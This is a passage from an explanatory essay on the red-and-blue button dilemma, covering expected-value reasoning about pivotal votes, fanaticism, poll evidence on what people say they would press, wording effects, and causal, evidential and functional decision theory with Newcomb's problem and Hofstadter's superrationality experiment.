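In a vote this large, love for particular people gives little reason to press blue. Suppose a voter's child is certain to press blue. Under the flat belief, pressing blue gives the voter a one-in-four-billion chance of saving the child and a 50% chance of dying herself. To press blue for the child's sake alone, she would have to value the child's life two billion times as much as her own. The case for blue depends on caring at least somewhat about billions of strangers.

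Some supporters of red think that many of those strangers have a weaker claim to rescue, because they could have pressed red and been safe. They think only people who press blue by mistake, or without understanding the rules, have a full claim. If one blue presser in ten has a full claim and the rest have none, *a* falls to 0.1. With the flat belief, the chooser presses blue only if *a* is above 0.5, so she presses red. With the bell curve centred on 60%, the threshold is only 0.042, so she still presses blue.

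The value of surviving also depends on the world she would be left in. If blue fails, perhaps three billion people die, and hospitals, farms and families are wrecked. Some people say they would rather die than live in that world. Few would still choose death when faced with it, but anyone who thinks such a life would be worth much less than the present one should give her own survival a value below 1 in the rule, which means she has less to lose by pressing blue.

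### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The other way to defend red is to keep the same weights and dismiss the pivotal case as too unlikely to consider, as Kreuder does in his article for the Prindle Institute.

Looking only at the most likely case can lead to the wrong choice. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a thousand voters who all favour a measure that passes only if every one of them votes. He argued that someone who wants the best result for the group would vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 would. The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* works through the example, assuming that each person who votes loses 1 unit and that the group gains 2,000 if the measure passes. One more vote then gives the group a net gain of 1,999 if the other 999 all vote and a loss of 1 if they don't, so voting is better when the chance that they all vote exceeds one in 2,000.

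Readers can test their own attitude with two buttons from Metcalf's *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting*. One has a 50% chance of killing two innocent people, and the other has a 25% chance of killing four. Anyone who thinks pressing one is as bad as pressing the other is already multiplying lives by probabilities, but may still wonder whether to do so when the chance is as small as one in four billion.

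Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough result can be better than any modest benefit, even a certain one. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* surveys the arguments for and against it. The continuum argument for fanaticism starts with a certain benefit and swaps it for a slightly less likely but much larger one, which seems an improvement. Repeating the swap many times leads to a minute chance of an enormous benefit, which is better than the original if each step is an improvement. Against fanaticism, Kosonen discusses money pumps, in which a person accepts a series of trades that each look good and ends up worse off for certain.

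As an alternative, Kosonen considers treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The answer then depends on the cutoff. In the eighteenth century Buffon proposed ignoring chances below one in 10,000, which would mean ignoring the chance that a press is pivotal. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested a cutoff of about one in two quadrillion, which would keep that chance in the calculation.

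Another problem is that this approach depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Under the flat belief, an exact split has a one-in-four-billion chance, but so does every other exact count between 25% and 75%. If the chooser ignored every count that unlikely, she would ignore all of them, including the two billion in which pressing blue kills her. To ignore the chance of saving others but not the risk to herself, she has to add up the cases in which she dies before applying the limit. That may be a sensible way to group them, but she would have to justify it.

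Derek Parfit, whom Barnett quotes, objects that engineers who ignored one-in-a-million chances would build unsafe nuclear reactors. A reactor has many components, and if each has such a chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. "When the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored," he writes. The engineers run their risk over and over, while the chooser presses once, so the analogy with the buttons isn't exact. But eight billion people press at the same time. If everyone who would otherwise press blue ignores the chance of being pivotal, together they can cause a defeat that each of them thought they couldn't affect.

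Someone can also reject the multiplication by holding that the value of saving lives levels off, a version of what Kosonen calls *bounded utilities*. If four billion deaths are only a million times as bad as one, a one-in-four-billion chance of preventing them is worth 0.00025 of a life, and red is clearly the better choice under the flat belief. But then, once enough people are in danger, saving another billion counts for hardly anything, and it is hard to see why the billionth death should be less bad than the first.

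None of these positions has won general agreement. But the case for blue doesn't require full fanaticism, because the stakes can't exceed the number of people alive. Someone can consistently reject a one-in-a-googol chance of an astronomical benefit and accept a one-in-four-billion chance when four billion lives are at stake.

### Whether one press in a crowd makes a difference

A related doubt is that one person's act makes no difference in a large group. In 1984 Parfit answered this doubt about voting by weighing the small chance of changing the result against the number of people affected. Shelly Kagan later applied similar reasoning to shopping. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold, a customer who buys one has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average the purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, although it most likely changes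 nothing.

Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan had not shown that every collective harm works like this, since in some cases no single act seems to make anyone worse off. Her objection is serious for cases like pollution, where many people each add a little, but it doesn't apply to the buttons, because their rules set an exact number at which everyone lives.

Mark Budolfson's objection is more relevant. He points out that waste and spare stock in a supply chain can make the chance of triggering an order much smaller than Kagan's average suggests, so that the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero. Similarly, the chooser can't work out how many people she saves on average by dividing the four billion at stake by the number of voters. The answer depends on how likely she thinks it is that the others will split exactly in half. If she expects the share to be either far above or far below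 half, she should expect her own press to have almost no effect.

All these calculations count her press as one vote. If her choice is also evidence of what similar people choose, it may count as many. The case of two identical reasoners covers this possibility.

### Whether payoffs already include concern for others

A game theorist might object that the argument from dominance still holds despite this. Payoffs already reflect whatever the player values, including any concern for other people. If red is dominant under the right payoffs, it is dominant for altruists too.

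The theorem holds whatever the payoffs measure, but red was dominant only because we assumed that the chooser, like the greedy version of Sarah in *Golden Balls*, cared only about her own outcome. If she also cares about others, her payoffs have to include that concern, and including it makes the third premise false.

Some economists infer payoffs from choices, so if someone presses blue, blue must have had the higher payoff. Then no one can ever choose a dominated option, and we can use the dominance argument to advise people only if we can find out what they care about before they choose.

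People may care about more than the number of deaths. Before defending red, Kreuder considers the virtue argument that pressing red may reveal callousness, or cynicism about what most people will do. Someone who cares about this has a reason to press blue that doesn't depend on being pivotal. How strong that reason must be depends on her risk of dying if she presses blue. Under the flat belief, she would have to value not pressing red more than half as much as her life. With the bell curve centred on 60%, a little over 2% as much would be enough, even if she put no value on the lives her press might save.

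## What people say they would press, and what wording changes

Someone who cares about other people's lives needs some idea of how many others will press blue before choosing a button. Polls are the most direct evidence of this, but they all ask about an imagined vote.

### The YouGov survey

The most careful of these polls is YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a web survey of 1,112 adult US citizens that ran from May 1 to 5, a week after Tim Urban's poll. YouGov picks respondents from a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the adult citizen population. A random half of the respondents saw Urban's question almost word for word, and the other half saw the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red.

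| | Blue | Red | Not sure | Yellow | Purple | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 19% | 17% | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Democrats | 75% | 13% | 12% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Independents | 66% | 14% | 20% | 52% | 25% | 22% |
| Republicans | 49% | 32% | 18% | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| College degree | 74% | 19% | 7% | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| No degree | 58% | 19% | 23% | 61% | 24% | 15% |

The margin of error is 3.9 points for the whole sample, which makes it about 5.5 points for each half. Blue and yellow differ by two points, and red and purple differ by five, so chance could easily explain both gaps.

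In the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023*, one contributor bet that nearly all of blue's lead came from people matching the colours to American political parties. That was wrong, since 62% chose yellow. Party colours may still have had some effect, because 49% of Republicans chose blue and 63% chose yellow. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 26 points with blue and 10 with yellow. But independents moved just as far the other way, from 66% with blue to 52% with yellow, for no obvious reason. Each half of the survey has only 150 to 210 people from each group, so a 14-point difference is near the edge of what chance alone would produce.

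Graduates were 16 percentage points more likely than other respondents to choose blue but no more likely to choose red, because fewer of them were unsure. The difference nearly disappeared when the colours were yellow and purple. This is weak evidence against the idea that people press blue because they haven't understood the rules, since we would then expect graduates to choose red more often.

YouGov changed only the colours between the two versions. Both pair the risky button with the words "everyone survives", and neither states outright that whoever presses the safe button is certain to live. YouGov also didn't ask what respondents expected other people to press, so we can't tell from the figures whether someone said blue to save others, because she was sure blue would win, or for both reasons.

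### Polls open to anyone

The online polls reached far more people but did not select respondents by sampling. Know Your Meme gives the results of three. In the Reddit poll of April 2023, about 2,600 people chose blue and 1,100 chose red, which is 70% for blue. The Twitter poll about pills that August drew 68,774 votes, and 64.9% were for blue. Urban's poll in April 2026 drew over 95,500 votes, and 57.9% were for blue.

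Results vary more among smaller groups. At one school, 50.5% of students chose blue and 47.3% chose red, with 2.2% unsure, according to Voices of Winchester's *Red vs Blue Button Brought to WT*. The opening post of the 2023 thread, whose writer thought only a few cranks should want blue, reports a 90–10 vote for red on the site rdrama.net.

Urban and YouGov asked almost the same question, so wording explains little of the difference between their results. Urban's poll had no option for people who were unsure. Excluding unsure respondents from YouGov's figures, 77% chose blue, 19 points more than in Urban's poll. Different people answered the two polls, and Urban's voters did so during a public argument. From a poll like Urban's alone, a chooser can learn something about one website's users but much less about everyone in the world.

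### The same payoffs in other words

The blender, the life vests and the version from Pirate Wires in which nothing happens to people who press red all describe the safe option as doing nothing. The blog post *Claude On The Red And Blue Buttons* contains a simpler version with a single black button, which people may press or walk away from. Rewordings can also favour blue. In one, a kidnapper holds a secret ballot on whether to release everybody or kill some people, and if killing wins, he kills those who voted for release.

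All of these give each person the same chances of living and dying as the original, apart from the treatment of ties. Some similar-looking variations do not, such as one in the 2023 thread where each person picks a pill for a random stranger while another stranger picks for them. The number of deaths depends on the pills in the same way, so an impartial chooser faces the same problem. But a self-interested chooser now does at least as well by picking blue as by picking red. Her pick can't endanger her, and if someone has picked blue for her, it might create the blue majority that saves her.

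There is less evidence about how much pure rewording changes people's answers, and some of it is self-reported. *Sawtooth Problems* (2026) is a long post by a blogger who confidently presses blue, but who would not step into a blender if everyone in the world were alone in a room with one, under the same rules. In that version, staying out no longer seems selfish to the blogger, and seems to be what everyone will obviously do, including the people the blogger loves. The blogger finds the two answers so hypocritical that most of the post is an attempt to reconcile them.

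Surveys on other subjects show how large such effects can be. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, reports that 76% of Americans support a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, while 45% support "amnesty" for essentially the same people. The two phrases may suggest different policies, so swapping them is not a pure rewording either. Still, if changing the buttons to blenders lowered YouGov's 64% by the same 31 points, only 33% of people would step in.

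### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a description can guide a group even when it changes nobody's payoffs. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Any place and time would do, as long as both chose the same. Most people picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Noon is no better than 11:40, but it stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that. A *focal point* is a combination of choices that people expect each other to aim for because it stands out.

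People who want nobody to die have a similar problem with the buttons. Nobody dies if everyone presses red or if a majority presses blue, so each of them wants to press the same button as the others. In the original wording, the phrase "everyone survives" comes right after the blue majority, which makes blue stand out. The blender wording draws attention to staying out instead.

A focal point can affect people who don't respond to the wording themselves, because they may expect others to. One contributor to the *Culture War Roundup* thread first favoured red, but switched to blue after thinking about family. The contributor's sister suspects that her husband is colour-blind, which he denies, so she might press blue in case he does so by accident. He knows what she suspects, so he might press blue to protect her. Their mother, knowing all this, would press blue to protect her daughter. This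 reasoning doesn't require anyone to be colour-blind, but it would never have started if the question had been about a blender instead of coloured buttons.

### Whether the wording should change the answer

People online disagree about whether a rational person may answer these versions differently. One side holds that because stepping into the blender and pressing blue have the same payoffs, the right choice is the same in both, however frightening or comforting the label. The other side replies that the result depends on what everyone else does, and that this depends on the description, so the chooser needs to know more than the payoffs.

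The first side is right about a chooser who cares only about surviving, because the safe option is weakly dominant for her in every version, whatever the wording leads her to expect the others to do.

The second side is right about someone who also values other lives, if the wording changes what she expects. Suppose she values her own life as much as ten strangers' lives, and expects about 60% of people to press blue but only about 40% to step into the blender. If each estimate has a standard deviation of five points, she should press blue and stay out of the blender. She applies the same values and the same rule in both cases, as the blogger in *Sawtooth Problems* may have done.

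The first side's criticism still applies to such a chooser if she expects the same share of people to take the risk in both versions and stays out of the blender only because blenders are horrible. It also applies if she believes everyone else looks only at the payoffs, because then the wording gives her no reason to expect them to choose differently in the two versions.

Supporters of equal answers also say that we should teach people to see through the labels instead of catering to their confusion. That may be good advice for a campaign before the vote, but it doesn't help a person who must choose a button alone when many others haven't been taught this.

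Some people care about what their choice expresses as well as what it causes. Voting "to kill some people" sounds much worse than staying out of a blender. But the wording doesn't make pressing red more callous than staying out of the blender, because in both cases the person secures her own life and withholds help from those who took the risk.

### From imagined votes to real ones

People risk nothing by answering a poll. In the 2023 thread, one quoted reply calls the blue lead "cost-free signaling" and predicts that red would win if voters believed they might die. A commenter on *Red vs Blue*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses instead that over 70% would press blue if the choice were real. No experiment can settle this, but economists have long compared what people say they would do with what they do when money is at stake.

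People often answer differently when the stakes are hypothetical. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, counts 36 studies comparing hypothetical with real stakes in a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth. In 26 of them, the typical result differed on at least one measure. The bias is especially large for public goods such as environmental protection, where people routinely say they would pay more than they actually will, by an average of 35% to 200% depending on the estimate. More recent studies have found no significant difference for some other measures, including scores on a short reasoning test and the rate at which people discount future money.

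The public goods results are the closest to the buttons, because in both cases people risk nothing by giving the generous answer to a hypothetical question. They suggest that polls overstate the blue share, but we can't tell by how much, since the experiments measured amounts of money rather than shares of voters, and the stakes were a few dollars rather than a life. If we applied the percentages anyway, YouGov's 77% among those who chose a button would fall to 57% at the low end of the range, which is above the threshold, and 26% at the high end, which is below it.

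Fitzgerald's main point is that hypothetical stakes can bias the measured effect of a treatment even if they don't bias the average answer. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the treatment and whether the stakes were real, and found that the two biases often differed and sometimes had opposite signs. This applies to YouGov's comparison of colours, which found that colour makes little difference when nobody can die. That doesn't rule out a difference when people can. Any poll that compares buttons with blenders has the same limitation.

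### How sure to be of a blue majority

If sampling error were the only source of error, a blue majority would be nearly certain, because 64% is about five standard errors above the threshold. Blue would still have a majority if everyone who was unsure pressed red.

Some of the people who said they would press blue might press red instead. If all the unsure respondents press red, blue loses once about 22% of its supporters switch. If the unsure divide in the same way as everyone else, blue can lose up to 35% of its supporters before it fails. Blue's margin is smaller in Urban's poll, where it would lose if one in seven of its voters switched. These are large shifts, but people may choose differently when they could actually die. The survey also covers only American adults, who are about 3% of the world's population, and gives no direct evidence about everyone else, including the toddlers in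 Urban's version.

With the original wording, a chooser can reasonably think that a blue majority is more likely than not, but she shouldn't be nearly sure of it. A bell curve centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points would summarise the evidence better than one with a standard deviation of 5. Widening the curve raises a blue presser's risk of dying from 2.3% to about 25%, though it also makes a near-tie more likely, which partly offsets the extra risk. Red is then better for someone who values her own life above the lives of about four strangers, instead of 24.

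For the blender, she can't even use the YouGov figures to decide where to centre the curve. Her own reluctance to step in may be her best evidence of what other people will do.

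## Two identical reasoners: choices that are not independent

One premise of the argument from dominance is that the players' choices are independent. Someone who treats her own reluctance to step into the blender as evidence about other people has given up that premise. Making the other player an exact copy of the chooser shows most clearly how much the argument depends on independence.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

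Suppose that a duplicate of Ann replaces Bob as her partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The duplicate has the same memories and weighs reasons in the same way. She sits in an identical cell and hears an identical offer, and each of them cares only about her own sentence. The payoffs are the same as before, so confessing is still strictly dominant. It gets Ann 4 instead of 3 if the duplicate stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the duplicate confesses.

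But if the two reason identically and nothing random affects their choices, they will make the same choice. The outcomes in the table worth 4 and 0 to Ann can't happen. Either both stay silent and get 3, or both confess and get 1.

Leslie (1991) imagines a double in a matching half of the universe who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. He says he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. He admits that this isn't true causation, but claims it is just as good for guaranteeing that something gets done. The theories below differ on whether he is right about that.

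### What independence requires

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning fails when the chooser's act helps to cause the result. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would rather not have studied:

| | She will pass | She will fail |
|---|---|---|
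| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails, but choosing on that basis is a mistake because studying affects whether she passes. If she has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 20% chance when she doesn't, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

So the columns of a table have to be independent of the rows, which could plausibly mean two things. A column is *probabilistically independent* of the choice if learning which option the chooser takes wouldn't change its probability. It is *causally independent* if the choice makes no difference to it. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* gives a definition by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, on which a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if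 it would hold after one exactly when it would hold after the other.

The student's columns fail both tests, so nobody defends her. Ann's columns pass one test, because nothing she does in her cell affects what happens in the copy's cell, but fail the other, because her choice is perfect evidence of what the copy chooses.

We can also draw Ann's table so that the columns pass the other test:

| | The copy does the same as Ann | The copy does the opposite |
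|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Ann confesses | 1 | 4 |

The payoffs are the same, but neither option is dominant in this table. With an exact copy, the left column is certain, and silence is better. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, draw both kinds of table and conclude that this one is "somehow a mistake", since it hides that Ann does better by confessing whatever her partner has chosen. A defender of silence would say that the original table is the mistake, because it treats outcomes that can't occur the same as those that can.

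### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers first argued about this conflict through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Someone with an excellent record has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if they predicted you would take that box alone.

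The million is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for people who take both.

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which professional philosophers were still divided, with 39.0% favouring taking both boxes and 31.2% favouring taking one.

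*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that anyone with a view about the prisoner's dilemma already has a view about Newcomb's problem, however artificial it may seem. Lewis changed only the prizes. Each of two prisoners may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. The result is still a prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis called "two Newcomb Problems side by side" because each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem with the partner's choice in place of the prediction.

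A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch. A fellow prisoner is a replica of sorts, though usually a poor one. Lewis's surprising point is how poor it can be. Let q be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, whichever choice you make. Leaving the thousand gives you a million with probability q. Taking it gives you $1,000 for certain and a million with probability 1 − q. So leaving it has the higher average when:

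q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

That is true whenever q is above 0.5005, so the two ways of reasoning conflict even if your partner matches you only slightly more often than a coin would. With Ann's payoffs, staying silent is worth 3q on average and confessing is worth 4(1 − q) + q, so silence has the higher average only if q is above two-thirds.

### Causal decision theory

According to *causal decision theory*, a rational person weighs each option by what it would cause, and holds fixed whatever she can't influence. Ann can't influence her copy, so she confesses. Lewis, who took this view, thought it rational to betray one's partner however alike the two might be, because each "would be ratted on or not regardless".

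The best argument for confessing is adapted from a case in Schwarz's textbook. Suppose a guard knows what the copy has already said and wants Ann to get the shortest possible sentence. He will advise her to confess whether the copy confessed or stayed silent. Ann knows this, so she can follow his advice without hearing it, and it is hard to see how not knowing the copy's choice could make staying silent better.

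Critics reply that causal reasoners always get 1 when they meet their copies, while people who stay silent always get 3 when they meet theirs. Defenders of causal reasoning usually answer that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. Likewise, people who leave Newcomb's problem with $1 million were lucky in what they were offered, and could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

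This defence works better for Newcomb's boxes, which somebody else filled, than for the two Anns. Nobody gave the silent pair a better deal than the confessing pair. Each Ann's prospects depend on what the other decides, and both decide by the same reasoning.

The disagreement is over what would have happened if one reasoner had chosen differently. The blog post *One David Lewis defects on another* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) considers two identical robots that have both confessed. One side says that if one robot had stayed silent, the other would have too. Lewis's side says the other would have confessed anyway. To imagine one robot choosing differently, we can suppose either that their common program was different, in which case both choices change, or that one robot departed from the program at the last moment, in which case only its choice changes. Both sides know exactly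 how the robots work, and no further fact about the robots determines which to suppose.

### Evidential decision theory

*Evidential decision theory* uses the same formula for the expected payoff, except that it weights each column by its probability given that the chooser takes that option. Ann gives "the copy is silent" a probability of 1 given that she stays silent and 0 given that she confesses, so she stays silent. Roughly, she takes the option she would be happiest to learn she had taken.

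The theory's main attraction is its results. If someone wants only money, and people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, taking one box seems to be the way to get it. The theory also uses only ordinary conditional probability, so it doesn't need an account of causation, which philosophers have never agreed on.

But an act that is a sign of a good outcome is not always worth choosing. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. In the textbook's version, smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for everyone else. The evidential expected payoff is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure that has no effect on one's genes. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner would pay a tenth of the possible million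 to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

Evidentialists answer the smoking case with the *tickle defence*. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, a person can notice whether she has that desire. Once she knows, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes, so she may as well smoke.

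The same defence can weaken the case for cooperating with someone who is merely similar. If Ann notices that she is inclined to confess, she already has most of the evidence that a like-minded Bob is inclined to confess too, and actually confessing adds little more. The defence doesn't weaken the case for cooperating with an exact copy, because the copy will do whatever Ann ends up doing, however well she knows her own inclinations.

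### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that a decision is the output of a procedure that may be running in several places. The slogan in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) is to choose "the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave". Ann and her copy run the same procedure. If it outputs silence, both stay silent, so she should want it to output silence.

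The best argument for the theory is that it seems to give the attractive answer in both hard cases. Ann stays silent and gets 3 instead of 1. The smoker may smoke, since her genes neither run her decision procedure nor depend on its output. Against a partner who reasons differently, such as a causal decision theorist, Ann confesses. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also covers partners whose procedures are only similar and whose choices match 80% of the time. With Ann's payoffs, the expected payoff is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for silence and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 for confessing.

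In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that the theory's central instruction is unclear. Ann has to ask what would happen if her procedure gave a different output than it does. But what a fixed procedure outputs for a fixed input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so she must suppose something mathematically impossible. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a good account of how to reason from one without reaching absurd conclusions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* likewise finds that the theory needs something like a formal account of logical causality, which doesn't yet exist.

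Schwarz also gives a case in which functional decision theory seems to do badly. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. So under the theory he should have children and be miserable, even though he has already been born.

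Schwarz prefers to account for cooperation through what people want. If Ann cares about her copy's sentence as much as her own, silence becomes dominant on the causal theory too. This changes the payoffs but not whether the choices are independent, so it doesn't help determine what a selfish Ann should do.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried out a version of this reasoning on twenty friends, as he describes in a *Scientific American* column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to each friend and asked for a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which would count against all nineteen others. In each pair, both got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that person got $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. The friends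 could not consult one another, and he told them to aim only for as much money as possible for themselves.

Hofstadter hoped they would reason as follows. All twenty are in the same position. If there is a rational answer, every rational person will reach it, just as schoolchildren in different counties will all find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either all of them cooperate or all of them defect, and $57 is better than $19. He called people who reason this way, and count on the others to do the same, *superrational*. He thought they should cooperate even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes in front of them. Similarly, a child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will now expect the other children to have written 39 too, though her correction didn't change what they wrote.

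Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the decision, wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Several cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

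Hofstadter was dismayed by the result, but a gap in his argument partly explains it. A causal decision theorist can agree that reason gives everyone the same answer and add that the answer is to defect. Even if everyone will choose alike, it doesn't follow that one player's choice determines what the others choose. Hofstadter half concedes this when he calls "take your pick" a misleading description of the situation, because the players have to work out the answer and can't just select it.

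The other difficulty is that Hofstadter's friends were not copies of each other. Suppose *m* of the other nineteen will choose whatever the chooser does, and *x* of the rest will cooperate regardless. Cooperating earns her 3(*m* + *x*) dollars and defecting earns her 19 + 4*x*. So even someone who accepts evidence about the others' choices as a reason to cooperate should do so only if 3*m* is greater than 19 + *x*. She needs at least seven people who choose as she does, and nine if six others will cooperate anyway. Almost none of the friends reasoned in his way, so a superrational friend would probably have lost money by cooperating.

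### The voting bloc

A contributor to the forum discussion *Hofstadter's Superrationality* draws the natural conclusion that a person who reasons like this is choosing only for a block of like-minded people. Ordinary elections work the same way. In an exercise from Schwarz's textbook, a voter would gain 200 if her candidate won, and voting costs her 1. Voting is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning by more than half a percentage point, but her own vote raises it by only about a hundredth of a point. If 1% or 2% of the candidate's supporters will decide as she does, for the same reasons, then in a close election her voting could be evidence of a much larger change. So an evidential reasoner probably votes, while a causal one stays home.

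For the red and blue buttons, we can divide the population into three groups. A share B will press blue whatever the chooser does. A share C, the *bloc*, will press whatever she presses, and includes her. Everyone else will press red. Blue wins if B + C is above 50%. With eight billion people:

| Fixed blue (B) | Bloc (C) | Fixed red | Deaths if she presses blue | Deaths if she presses red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
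| 30% | 25% | 45% | 0 | 2.4 billion |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 2.8 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 55% | 5% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When B is 30% and C is 25%, the bloc decides the result. If she presses blue, the blue share is 55% and everyone lives. If she presses red, it is 30% and everyone who pressed blue dies. When C is 5%, pressing blue raises the share to 35%, which is too low to save anyone, and the 400 million members of the bloc, including her, die as well.

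In general, the bloc saves the fixed blue pressers by pressing blue if B is below 50% and B + C is above it. If B + C is below 50%, pressing blue only adds the bloc to the dead. If B is already above 50%, the bloc's choice makes no difference to who survives.

Belonging to the bloc never gives a chooser who cares only about surviving a reason to press blue, because a red presser lives whatever the bloc does. Ann, by contrast, did better with silence because she benefited from her copy's silence. Even if everyone in the world were a copy of the chooser, all-red and all-blue would be equally good, since everyone would survive either way. Correlation can favour blue only for someone who also wants to save the people who press blue regardless.

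A causal decision theorist would not base her choice on the table's last two columns, because her press determines only her own vote. If the rest of the bloc is going to press blue, they will do so even if she presses red, and her red press will almost certainly harm nobody. She would go back to the pivotal-vote rule.

### What a bloc does to the earlier odds

In practice nobody knows B. Take the flat belief used earlier, from 25% to 75%, under which a lone blue vote saves one other person on average at a 50% risk to the voter. Now suppose that the chooser votes with a bloc of 100 people, herself included. On average their votes save 100 others and cost 50 lives within the bloc. If her life counts as much as *w* strangers' lives, blue is better when:

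100 > 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × w

This holds if *w* is below 101. The cutoff has risen from two strangers to 101 because her own death is now a small part of what is at stake. A person who would never risk her life at even odds for one stranger could press blue with a clear conscience if she thought a few hundred others were deciding as she does and accepted that this should affect her choice.

Under the pessimistic belief, a bell curve centred on 40% with a spread of 5 points, the bloc has the opposite effect. On average, a hundred blue votes save 54 people and lead to about 98 deaths, so there is more reason to press red than there was for a lone voter. A small bloc strengthens the case for whichever option an impartial chooser would have picked with only her own vote.

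### Estimating the size of the bloc

C covers only the people whose choice the chooser should expect to be different if her own were different. This is not the same as the share of people who will press the same button as her. In YouGov's survey, 64% said they would press blue, but most of them would say so whatever she did.

The number of people she should count as choosing with her depends partly on the decision theory. Causal decision theorists count only her. Functional decision theorists count those who reach their answer by the same procedure as she does, which excludes toddlers, people who press at random and almost everyone who goes by instinct. Evidential decision theorists count anyone whose choice hers gives evidence about, for whatever reason.

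The evidential answer also depends on what she already knows. One contributor to *Hofstadter's Superrationality* points out that someone who meets such a problem for the first time, with no idea how others behave, has only herself as a data point. If she starts out thinking every blue share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then by the standard updating formula, pressing blue raises the share she expects to two-thirds, and pressing red lowers it to one-third.

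Polls take away most of that influence. About 550 people saw the blue version of YouGov's question. If she counts herself as one more respondent, pressing blue instead of red changes the expected blue share by less than a fifth of a percentage point, though that is still about 14 million votes among eight billion people. But the poll respondents risked nothing, and she would be choosing with her life at stake. Her press would therefore be evidence about something the polls didn't measure, which is a reason to give it more weight. The tickle defence supports giving it less weight, because she has usually noticed which way she is leaning by the time she presses.

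These considerations support estimates from one person to many millions. Nobody has a method for deciding which is right, and a chooser who wants to press blue can easily persuade herself that her bloc is large.

### When correlation favours red

Correlation between choices doesn't always favour the generous option, though people tend to appeal to it in that option's defence. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1 million, and volunteers get nothing. A single volunteer would therefore win $1 million for each of the other 999. But because the agents are identical and can't choose at random, either all of them volunteer and lose $1 each, or none do and nobody loses anything. Not volunteering is dominant and is also what the evidence favours here,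 and all three theories recommend it.

With the buttons, correlation favours red whenever the bloc is too small to reach the threshold, because choosing blue then only adds deaths. The people most likely to choose as the chooser does, for the same reasons, include her friends, siblings and grown children. If she values them more than strangers, a failed blue bloc is worse for her than the same number of deaths among strangers.

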